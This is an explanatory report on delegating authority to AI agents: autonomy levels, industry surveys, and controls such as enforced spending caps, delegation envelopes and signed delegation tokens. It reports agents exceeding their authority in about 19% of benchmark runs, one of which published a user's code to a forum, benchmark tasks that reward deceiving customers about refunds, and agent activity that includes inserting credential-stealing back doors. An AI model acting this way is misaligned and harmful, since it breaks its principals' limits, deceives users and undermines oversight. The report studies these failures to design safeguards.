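# When AI agents are trusted to act: constraint, monitoring and accountability

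## What it means to delegate an action to an AI agent

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Most current agents combine a large language model (LLM), the kind of model that powers chatbots, with software that turns the model's output into commands for other programs. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. Delegating to an agent means giving it a task and the authority to carry it out within stated limits. People do this readily in some kinds of work, but in others they use the same models only for advice or require a person's approval before the agent acts.

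The word "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) show in *Defining AI Agents* by comparing two companies' versions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centres on an LLM that directs its own steps and use of tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe that process as a loop: the agent plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. An agent handling a refund request might look up the order, find two orders under the same name, ask the customer for an order number, and only then pay. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots from the category because the model in them does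 not control the course of the work.

### Advice and action

Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. One system might read the message, find the order and advise a clerk to issue the refund. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, calls such systems assistive because a person still carries out the action. An agent with access to the shop's payment system also reads the message and finds the order, but it then sends the $60 itself and emails the customer to confirm.

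Now suppose both are wrong, because the customer bought the kettle somewhere else. The clerk may notice the mistake and ignore the recommendation, losing a few seconds. But the agent has already sent the customer the money and a written confirmation, so someone at the shop has to find the error, decide whether to ask for the money back, and absorb the loss if the customer refuses. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), sets out five levels of permitted autonomy and places this boundary between the second level, where agents only recommend, and the third, where "failures become actions rather than advice".

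The boundary between advice and action is not sharp. Advice does harm when people follow it without checking, and a clerk who accepts four hundred recommendations a day at two seconds each is hardly deciding anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if formal approvals are pro forma, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration specifies. Sending a message can also be an action. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) contains a test task in which a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although none of the agent's tools can issue a credit. An agent that sends the confirmation anyway moves no money, but it gives the customer a promise from the company, which the same sentence would not have done as a draft on a clerk's screen.

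The difference depends on whether a person has a real chance to stop an output before it takes effect. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," said Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. An agent may work for hours or days before anyone looks at what it has done, whereas a chatbot's user sees each answer as it comes.

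### Capability, authority and autonomy

Discussions of agents often conflate an agent's capability (what it is able to do), its authority (what it is permitted to do), and its autonomy (how far it decides and acts without human involvement in a given deployment). Each can change while the others stay fixed, as the refund agent example shows.

Suppose the shop's agent can read messages and order records, and may pay refunds of up to $500 without approval. If the shop replaces the underlying model with one that can also judge photographs of damage, the agent's capability increases, but its authority and autonomy stay the same. If the shop instead keeps the old model and raises the limit to $1,000, only the agent's authority changes. In a simulation in *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), that change alone would have let through 89 of the 312 actions that the system had refused. If the shop keeps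 both the old model and the $500 limit but requires a clerk to approve each payment, the agent has much less autonomy, while its capability and authority are unchanged.

Organisations have long limited what employees are allowed to do, even when they are able to do more. Zheng and colleagues draw a parallel with a junior accountant, who can be fully capable of signing off a large payment and still need a manager's signature. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, gives the example of a machine that is allowed to run by itself in a warehouse but not in a care home, even though the machine is the same.

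Zheng and colleagues put authority and autonomy on a single scale, which obscures the difference between them, although they observe that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope. An agent that pays refunds of up to $20 with nobody watching has high autonomy and very little authority, while one that prepares $50,000 refunds for a director's signature has high authority and very little autonomy. A shop that wants to reduce its risk can limit either one, but the two options take quite different amounts of staff time.

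Authority also differs from instruction. A shop may write "never refund more than $500" in its instructions to the model, which will influence what the model proposes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that such text does not by itself create an enforceable boundary. The shop can enforce the limit with a payment system that rejects larger refunds.

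### The parties to a refund

Even a $60 refund involves several parties. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the shop. The developer builds the model or the agent. Many businesses buy a finished customer-service agent from a specialist supplier, so the model and the agent may have different developers. The deployer puts the agent to use. The shop is both deployer and principal, but if a bank offers its clients a shopping agent, the bank is the deployer and each client is a principal. The user is whoever makes the request, here the customer with the kettle.

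The user's interests can conflict with the principal's. In one task in the *Era by Eon* benchmark, the company instructs the agent never to admit that it has refused a refund, and to say that the finance department has the request, although nobody has sent it there. An agent that obeys serves its principal by deceiving its user, and the benchmark counts the reply as wrong.

Affected third parties have made no request. In another task from the same benchmark, two customer accounts look alike. An agent that picks the wrong one alters the account of someone who never wrote to the company or agreed to anything, and who may not find out for weeks.

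### What passes to the agent, and what cannot

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the fullest definition of delegation. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task that also includes a "transfer of authority, responsibility, accountability", clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and some means of establishing trust between the parties. The definition deliberately excludes simply dividing a job into pieces and handing them out. A shop that connects a model to its payment system and tells it to handle refunds has allocated a task, but to meet the definition the shop must also decide how much the agent may pay, on what grounds, and who answers for mistakes.

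Accountability is the item on that list that is difficult to apply to an AI agent. An employee who pays out refunds carelessly can be fired, and that risk encourages care. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not influence an AI agent in this way. They conclude that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for its actions and for the limits on them. So in the refund case, the software receives the authority to pay, but a person or a company has to be accountable. This is compatible with Mateescu's account, drawn from organisation theory, in which delegation redistributes responsibility without removing it.

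The principal must also retain some authority over the agent. Mateescu holds that users must remain able to suspend, modify or revoke what they have delegated. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of delegation. Once nobody retains authority over an agent's pursuit of its goals, delegation has ended and the agent is acting on its own. By that standard, a self-driving car is still a delegate as long as its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip.

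### Five roles for the human

A principal can stay involved to different degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each defined by the user's role. Its example is an agent that helps write a research report. The table applies the levels to the refund desk.

| Level | Human role | What the person does | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
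| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work; calls on the agent for help | The clerk handles the claim and asks the agent to find the order or draft a reply |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent; can take over its part at any time | The agent checks the order while the clerk writes to the customer, and the clerk can step in on either task |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work | The agent handles the claim and asks how lenient to be with a long-standing customer |
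| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent cannot proceed or reaches an action that needs consent | The agent settles ordinary claims and asks the clerk to approve a refund above $500 |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log; can only switch the agent off | The agent settles every claim by itself |

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and they give that user the power to steer, approve or stop the agent's actions. This scheme needs one adjustment for a refund desk, where the customer makes the request but the shop's clerk has those powers, because customers would presumably approve most of their own refunds.

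Feng and colleagues' central claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent can work at level 1, and a weak one can work at level 5 if the task is narrow enough. They consider level 1 suitable for high-stakes expert work, where an unsupervised error is costly and the absence of a person raises legal questions, and level 4 suitable for large numbers of low-stakes decisions. They are wary of level 5 because small errors can compound over many steps, though they see a case for it inside a sealed test environment. The levels describe how agents are designed, so finding out how much autonomy organisations grant in practice requires measurement.

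### Three conditions for letting an agent act

One explanation is that people choose the higher levels where they can limit what the agent may do, see what it does in time to intervene, and hold an identifiable party accountable for the result.

A constraint is a limit, set in advance, on the actions an agent can take or the damage it can do. The $500 ceiling in the payment system is one, and a cap on each day's total refunds would be another, since both would hold even if the model made a mistake.

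Monitoring means observing an agent's actions before, during or after they happen, so that someone can intervene or correct them. A supervisor at the shop might review the day's refunds before the bank processes them that evening. The same check a month later would still find mistakes, but the shop could do less about them.

Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an outcome and can face consequences for it. If the agent debits the wrong customer, that customer needs to be able to complain to someone who has the power and a reason to correct the error. This requires attribution, which means establishing which agent acted, under whose authority, and what the action caused.

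How hard these conditions are to meet depends a good deal on the action, including its reversibility, which is how completely, quickly and cheaply someone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending an email outside the organisation, deleting a database or executing a financial trade as irreversible. Refunds fall in between. The shop can correct a wrongful refusal the next day by apologising and paying, but it can recover a wrongful payment only if the customer cooperates or the shop spends more effort than $60 is worth. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool by reversibility and financial impact, among other things, and lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, also names reversibility as a factor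 in an agent's risk, along with the scope of its actions and its level of autonomy.

Verification cost is the time and expertise needed to tell whether an agent's work is right. It can vary within a single request. Anyone can quickly compare the refund with the order price, but checking whether the kettle arrived cracked may require a photograph, a return shipment and someone's judgement. When checking takes a lot of time or expertise, a person can watch everything an agent does and still not know whether to stop it.

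### The same model, different permissions

How much an AI model may do without permission varies between industries, even when the model is the same, and it also varies within software development. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with software organisations, including several safety-critical ones that restricted AI to completing short stretches of code within components that humans had defined. Another organisation let agents help write requirements, code and tests, and even analyse legal documents, with people mostly overseeing the work.

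Capability is another plausible explanation, since a model that acts alone in one field may be worse at the work in another. Reid and colleagues call software engineering the exception among fields, because programs can check the output automatically and errors come to light quickly. These features also give developers a good signal for training the model. Easy verification therefore makes agents better at software and their work easier to supervise, so capability and ease of supervision both predict that software teams will delegate early.

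A principal may not let an agent do everything it is able to do. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems at ExxonMobil that are restricted in this way. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The company judged it able to work towards a goal without step-by-step supervision, but has people approve its consequential actions because a badly run repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. The company judged it able to carry out tasks under supervision, but allows it only to advise because its conclusions are hard to check against any independent record and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

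## How much autonomy agents have been given in different industries

ExxonMobil's two systems show where one company separated advice from action, and several larger studies from 2026 suggest where others do. Anthropic analysed records of what agents did, a research team questioned people who build agents, and three surveys asked companies what they allow. Some of these studies count actions and others count systems, firms or individual respondents, so the same percentage can mean quite different things in different studies.

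### Nearly a million actions by Claude agents

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to its Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file, querying a database or sending a message. Anthropic had Claude classify each call from its context, including the preceding instructions and conversation. Privacy constraints prevented staff from reading the underlying records, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

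Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. Anthropic acknowledges that the sampling method exaggerates software's lead, because an agent that makes many calls appears in the sample more often. A coding agent may edit files a hundred times in an afternoon, while a refund agent may settle a claim in four calls. The figure therefore measures agents' activity, and the number of companies using agents in each industry could show a very different pattern.

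About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer. All three percentages are averages across industries.

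When staff checked a set of Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. An agent that moderates a discussion forum, for example, reads people's messages, and a classifier could mistake one for an instruction even if nobody is supervising the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, and the true share of calls with a person visibly involved is probably below 73%.

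The data can also undercount human checking, because Anthropic's records would not include any review that a company's staff do in a separate system before an agent's output takes effect. The 73% figure is an upper bound only on the human involvement that Claude could infer from the records, so the total amount of checking could be higher or lower.

### Scores for risk and autonomy

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and a 10 meant the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one meant it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic set no criteria for the points on either scale and relied on Claude's general judgement. The scores are useful for comparing kinds of action, but a 6 does not represent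 twice the risk of a 3.

Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. The table shows some of the clusters it listed as high in risk or autonomy.

| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding disguised back doors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
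| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most actions were low in risk, while autonomy varied widely. Few clusters scored high on both risk and autonomy, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest, including attempts to steal data, were security tests. The medical and monitoring clusters fit the idea that people supervise agents more closely when mistakes matter more. The cryptocurrency cluster is harder to interpret. Its risk score of 2.2 seems low for an action that Tomašev and colleagues would call irreversible, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so the data would not show an unusual and dangerous use by a single company.

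Human involvement was lower on more complex tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, as having a person involved, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form that computers can run). Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may take on more of the complex tasks. Difficult tasks are not necessarily dangerous. A faulty compiler, for example, can stay on a developer's computer without doing any harm until someone tests it.

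Autonomy also changed over time. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of work periods grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Because the growth was steady, with no jump when a new model came out, Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. But the number of users was growing quickly and the product was improving over the same months, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from increased trust. The data also come from a single product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

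### Systems in production

API records show individual actions but little about the organisation around them. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked the people who build agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with a system in production and six with a pilot. They also received 306 responses to an online survey and based their main results on the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot.

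Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% reported at most ten, including 47% who reported fewer than five. The researchers found much higher step counts among research prototypes. The teams they interviewed said they limited steps deliberately, partly because an agent's planning was unpredictable.

In 16 of the 20 cases described in the interviews, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One system helps clinicians get approval from insurers before treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks, always in that order. The agent decides how to complete each task but cannot change the plan. Another system investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers, but is not allowed to change the live software. Only one team let its agent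 explore freely, but only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's mistakes cannot affect live systems.

A step count is a rough measure of autonomy. One step might retrieve a document and another might transfer $50,000, so an agent that stops after three steps can do more damage than one that runs for hundreds in a sandbox. The count also depends on what each developer regards as a step, and Pan and colleagues relied on developers' answers without auditing the systems. They pooled the step counts across industries, so readers cannot tell from the 68% figure whether a hospital's agents stop sooner than a bank's.

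Their survey shows agents spreading well beyond software. Respondents placed 48% of deployed systems in technology, 44% in finance and banking, and 42% in corporate services, with some systems in more than one category. Finance is far more prominent here than in Anthropic's data. The difference in units probably explains part of this, since the survey counts a bank's agent that makes ten calls a day and a coding agent that makes ten thousand as one system each.

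The main users were employees of the deploying organisation for 52% of the systems, outside customers for 40% and other software for the rest. Several teams said they released agents internally first because errors there did less harm and experts were nearby to catch them. Even the agents that served outside customers usually supported a human expert, who made the final check.

The sample favours successful projects because teams that had abandoned their agents had nothing in production to describe. Pan and colleagues also recruited largely through professional networks and events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They present their percentages as evidence of how practitioners work and warn against reading them as fixed rates for the whole economy.

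### British financial firms

Financial regulators in Britain asked firms about levels of autonomy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), presents the regulators' fourth survey on the subject. According to DIGIT's news report *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about agents.

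| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Initiate and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have agents at several levels. A bank with a hundred agents that summarise documents and one that resets passwords would count in each of the first two rows. The table therefore shows the share of firms with any agents at each level, and the share of agents or of work at the higher levels could be much smaller.

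The two middle rows are hard to rank by autonomy. An agent that acts within predefined rules without consulting anyone may have more autonomy than one that stops for approval, even though the label for the second, "conditional autonomy", sounds more advanced. Only the last row clearly describes an agent that works largely on its own, and it represents about two firms.

The same survey shows large differences between kinds of action. Firms most often used agents for coding and general office productivity. Agents sent automated messages to customers at 16% of firms, or 34% including those that planned to start. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. All the firms were in one industry and one country, so differences between industries cannot explain why more of them used agents for coding than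 for payments.

The regulators caution that the results describe the participating firms and are not a comprehensive assessment of the sector. The firms were also describing their practices to the authorities that supervise them, which may have encouraged conservative answers. The last row contains only two firms, so one more or one fewer would change that result by half.

### How 93% and 5% describe the same firms

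Another 2026 survey of finance seems to contradict the British one. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practices for cloud computing and AI, reported in *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026) that 62% of organisations had deployed agents and that 93% of those had granted them "some form of autonomy". CIO Dive, a trade publication, later omitted "some form of" and reported that 93% of the firms with agents were giving them autonomy.

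According to the Cloud Security Alliance's full report, *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), 7% of organisations that used agents gave them no autonomy and left every decision to people. Another 55% allowed limited autonomy, with agents performing tasks under active human oversight. A further 33% let agents act independently in low-risk situations within set limits, and 5% let them act independently on critical matters. The 93% figure combines the last three groups, and more than half of the organisations in it kept their agents under active oversight.

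The result therefore depends on how independent an agent must be before someone calls it autonomous. The right-hand column below shows each share multiplied by the 62% of respondents whose organisations used agents.

| What counts as autonomy | Share of organisations using agents | Approximate share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent performs tasks, even under active oversight | 93% | 58% |
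| The agent acts independently, at least in low-risk situations | 38% | 24% |
| The agent acts independently on critical matters | 5% | 3% |

The apparent contradiction largely disappears under the strictest definition. About 3% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents reported high autonomy, compared with 2% of the British firms. The middle categories of the two scales are harder to match. The alliance used "conditional autonomy" for agents that act alone when the risk is low, while the British regulators used it for agents that need approval for certain actions. A refund agent that pays small claims by itself and asks a clerk about large ones would fit both descriptions.

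The figures also depend on how an agent is defined. The Cloud Security Alliance defined agents broadly enough to include simple task-oriented bots. It found that 63% of organisations with agents used them for customer service, which included chatbots that answer enquiries, and 20% used them for trading and investment management, which included algorithmic trading. Financial firms have run trading algorithms for decades without calling them agents, so the wider definition may explain part of the gap between the 20% and the British 9%.

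The alliance's figures are less exact than they look. It collected 340 responses between January and March 2026, partly through its own membership, and describes the results as directional. The respondents were individuals, so several could have worked at the same large bank. Anjuna, which sells software for controlling AI agents, commissioned the survey and had a commercial interest in the finding that agents were gaining autonomy faster than firms could govern them. The breakdown may still be right, and its low figure for high autonomy agrees with the regulators' survey.

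### Look-up access at goods companies

Companies that make, move and sell goods reported tighter limits than financial firms. PYMNTS's *Wholesale Writes the AI Playbook* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. PYMNTS, which publishes news and research on payments and commerce, asked how much authority the executives would grant an AI agent today. All 20 in wholesale, 18 of the 20 in retail and 17 of the 20 in construction and manufacturing would let an agent look up information but take no action with it. One retailer would allow some actions with human approval, and the remaining four companies preferred to give agents no access.

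The average wholesale firm used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, compared with about 31 in the other two groups, and three-quarters of wholesalers used it to draft contracts and proposals. Yet wholesalers were also the most uniform in refusing to let agents act, so how widely a company uses AI is a poor guide to how much authority it gives agents.

Twenty firms is a small sample, and PYMNTS calls the figures directional. Even if one in seven large wholesalers allowed agents to act, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The Distribution Strategy Group's *State of Agentic AI in Distribution 2026* (2026), a larger survey from the same month, offers a partial check. It found that three in four of the 146 North American wholesale distribution executives surveyed were exploring agents, running pilots or only watching. The remaining quarter were expanding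 their use of agents, although some of those agents may only look things up.

The survey question may also have made firms look stricter than a count of their working systems would. An executive who would refuse to give "an AI agent" any authority in general may still use a supplier's software that reorders stock automatically, without thinking of it as an agent. The British regulators asked what firms had deployed, so their 46% for rule-bound actions is not comparable with the single retailer in this survey. Finance may well be ahead of wholesale, but the size of the gap is unknown.

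Survey answers about agent autonomy can change quickly. PYMNTS (2026) reported that 98.3% of chief product officers at large companies refused to give agents meaningful autonomy in August 2025, but only 63.3% did so in November. The 35-point fall may reflect a real change in opinion, or the answers may never have been very firm. In May 2026, almost none of the technology executives surveyed at goods companies would let an agent act. They held different jobs from the product officers and answered a different question, so the three results are not good evidence of a trend.

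Adoption was rising over the same period. PYMNTS's *Half of Automated Firms Move Fast on Agentic AI* reports that in August 2025, 20% of technology companies were using agents or planned to, compared with 7% of goods companies and 4% of service companies. PYMNTS (2026) found that by November, nearly 20% of goods and manufacturing firms had active pilots and technology companies had extended their lead. These figures count companies that use or plan to use agents, regardless of how much authority the agents have.

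The executives in the May survey expected to allow more autonomy in future. Semi-autonomous AI with human oversight was the main five-year goal of 85% of wholesalers, 60% of retailers and 55% of construction and manufacturing firms, and none chose full autonomy.

### The pattern and its possible causes

In finance and at goods companies, agents that retrieve information or support a decision are much more common than agents that act alone on something important. In the British survey, permission also varies by action within a single industry, and firms are most reluctant to let agents move money or decide a customer's case. The evidence for ranking whole industries is weaker. Software has the most agent activity and the longest recorded stretches of independent work, but no study here measured autonomy on the same scale across software, finance, medicine and retail. The evidence on medicine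 is mainly individual examples, such as the insurance-approval system and the cluster of record look-ups.

The causes are harder to establish. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* attributes the look-up limit at goods companies to governance rather than capability, but the survey results it cites cover what executives allow, not why they allow it. Pan and colleagues' interviews with 20 teams address the reasons more directly, because teams said they restricted agents to keep them reliable. This is good evidence of what the teams believed they were doing, but it does not show whether the underlying problem was a lack of control or a lack of capability, since a team has less need to restrict an agent that seldom makes mistakes.

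A payment is harder to reverse than a draft of computer code, it is subject to different rules, and the agent may be worse at making payments than at writing code. Each of these differences could make a bank cautious, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show how much each contributes. A stronger test would follow similar firms over time as one condition changed. For example, if some firms gained a reliable way to cap or cancel an agent's payments, the study would record whether those firms then let their agents pay while the others continued to refuse.

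## Limiting what an agent can do

Besides capping payments, a company can restrict which tools and data an agent can reach, which actions it may take, how long its permission lasts and where it runs. Suppose the online shop with the refund agent has a second agent buy its packaging. The shop might limit that agent as follows.

| What the shop limits | Limit on the packaging buyer |
|---|---|
| Tools and data | It can read stock levels and sellers' catalogues, but not customer records |
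| Actions | It can place orders, but not add new sellers |
| Amount | It can spend $10,000 in total and $4,000 with any one seller |
| Time | Its permission ends at 5 p.m. on Friday |
| Environment | It runs on a computer that can connect only to approved sellers |

Other industries use similar controls, such as pre-trade limits in finance, operating areas for driverless cars and staged releases of software. The strictest limit on an agent's environment is a sandbox, where the agent could practise placing orders without any seller receiving them.

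*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes limits on resources, such as files and websites, from limits on tasks. Resources are easier to control because ordinary software can list the permitted ones and block the rest. A task such as "buy suitable packaging" is harder to define, and a list of approved websites will not stop the agent from ordering boxes of the wrong size. The paper recommends starting with resource limits, since these still hold if someone tricks the model.

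Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the authority its task requires. The agent that buys the shop's packaging does not need customers' addresses, so the shop can withhold them and prevent the agent from leaking them.

### Enforced limits and written instructions

Like the refund agent's $500 limit, the $4,000 cap is only an instruction until the payment system enforces it.

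In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents keep to their instructions when nothing else restricts them. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one task, the user lets an agent consult a programming forum to diagnose an error, but does not authorise it to post there. In one run, the agent published the user's code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix.

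The researchers ran every task with four models in 24 configurations, and deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. Setting the models to reason more made almost no difference.

The researchers built the tasks from known failures and included pressures that could lead an agent to overstep, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. They also checked only for actions specified in advance, so they may have missed other violations. Still, even the best configuration exceeded its authority in about one run in ten, which is too often for a shop to rely on a written limit where a mistake would be expensive.

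For an agent that books flights, South and colleagues recommend a booking service that stores the user's credit card securely and enforces the spending limit itself, so the user does not have to trust the model with the card number.

Some systems combine enforcement with a model's judgement. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), the surrounding software blocks every tool that changes data until a model has confirmed that the company's policy allows its use. If the model misinterprets the policy, the software can still allow a tool it should have blocked. South and colleagues suggest using a model earlier, to translate a user's plain-language rules into formal permissions. The user then checks these permissions, and conventional software enforces them.

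### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a general definition of the actions an agent may take by itself. They call this set the delegation envelope. An action belongs to it only if it meets four conditions, which they call predicates:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is the set of actions available to the agent, and ∧ means "and". The semantic predicate σ requires the action to match what the principal asked for. The evidentiary predicate ε requires acceptable grounds, such as a current price. The procedural predicate π requires an approved method, and the institutional predicate ι requires the right authority. The agent must ask at the boundary of the envelope, and outside it the agent must refer the decision to someone else or do nothing.

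The packaging buyer's spending limits are part of the institutional predicate. Suppose the buyer has spent $3,500 with seller A and $3,000 with seller B by Wednesday, $6,500 in total. The table shows four possible next orders, each starting from those amounts.

| Proposed order | Total spent afterwards | Spent with that seller | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 from A on Wednesday | $7,300 | $4,300 | No, over the seller cap |
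| $800 from B on Wednesday | $7,300 | $3,800 | Yes |
| $4,000 from C on Wednesday | $10,500 | $4,000 | No, over the total budget |
| $500 from C at 5:01 p.m. on Friday | $7,000 | $500 | No, the permission has expired |

The $800 order from seller B must still meet the other three predicates. It fails the semantic predicate if the boxes are too small for the shop's products, and the evidentiary predicate if the price comes from last year's catalogue. If the shop requires the agent to compare sellers first, an order placed without a comparison fails the procedural predicate, even if the price is the lowest available.

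An agent often cannot be certain that an action meets all four predicates. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a probabilistic version, in which the required confidence depends on how serious the action is:

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

The left side is the probability that all four predicates hold, given what has happened so far and the rules that apply. R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that stays the same or rises as severity increases. The shop might require 90% confidence for a returnable $50 order and 99% for a $3,000 order of printed boxes that it can't return. An agent with 95% confidence could place the small order but would have to ask before placing the large one.

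The requirement is stricter than it looks because all four predicates must hold together. If each has an independent 97% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.97⁴, or about 89%, so even the $50 order would need approval.

The probability is hard to estimate. Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework without new data, and they warn that measures of remaining uncertainty can be badly calibrated or gamed. An overconfident model could approve its own mistakes. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping the spending caps out of the estimate, since the payment system can calculate the totals exactly. Probabilities are more useful for questions such as whether the boxes are suitable.

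### Tying an agent's permissions to a user

A seller cannot tell from the shop's internal limits whether the agent represents the shop. South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which would let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user has granted it the necessary permissions.

Their proposal extends OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol that lets a person give one online service limited access to an account at another without sharing a password. It uses three tokens. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. The delegation token can also specify what the agent may do, when its permission expires and how a service can check whether that permission has been revoked. The shop's purchasing manager would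 log in, register the packaging buyer and sign the delegation token. A seller could then verify all three tokens before accepting an order.

The token can also list the agent's limitations for the other party. South and colleagues describe a medical agent that logs in with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had a doctor's abilities and sends it a file that includes a video, which the agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it may not have used all the information. A token that listed this limitation could have prompted the portal to request a human review.

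Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, according to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). If the packaging buyer and the refund agent use the same key, a service that checks only the key cannot give them different permissions.

### Passing authority to other agents

The packaging buyer might ask a second agent to search for prices. The second agent needs to read catalogues but not to place orders, so the buyer should pass on only part of its authority. This narrowing is called attenuation. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) lists it as one of six types of delegation.

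| Type | What it means | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent acts for the delegator without constraints | The agent can do anything the purchasing manager can |
| Scoped, with attenuation | The agent receives only some of the delegator's permissions | The price-search agent can read catalogues but not order |
| Conditional | The permission applies only in stated circumstances | The buyer can order only when stocks are low |
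| Depth-bounded | Agents can pass authority on only a fixed number of times | The price-search agent cannot recruit another agent |
| Temporal | The permission applies only for a stated period | The buyer's authority ends on Friday |
| Group | Several principals must agree | Two managers must approve before the buyer can order abroad |

These types can be combined, so the price-search agent could have read-only access that expires in an hour and can't be passed on. Ibrahim and Li would let an agent use a resource only if a chain of valid delegations leads back to a person with permission to use it and the agent is working in an active session that covers the resource. In one of their examples, a user, Bob, delegates to an agent for an hour. After that, the agent automatically loses access to Bob's documents.

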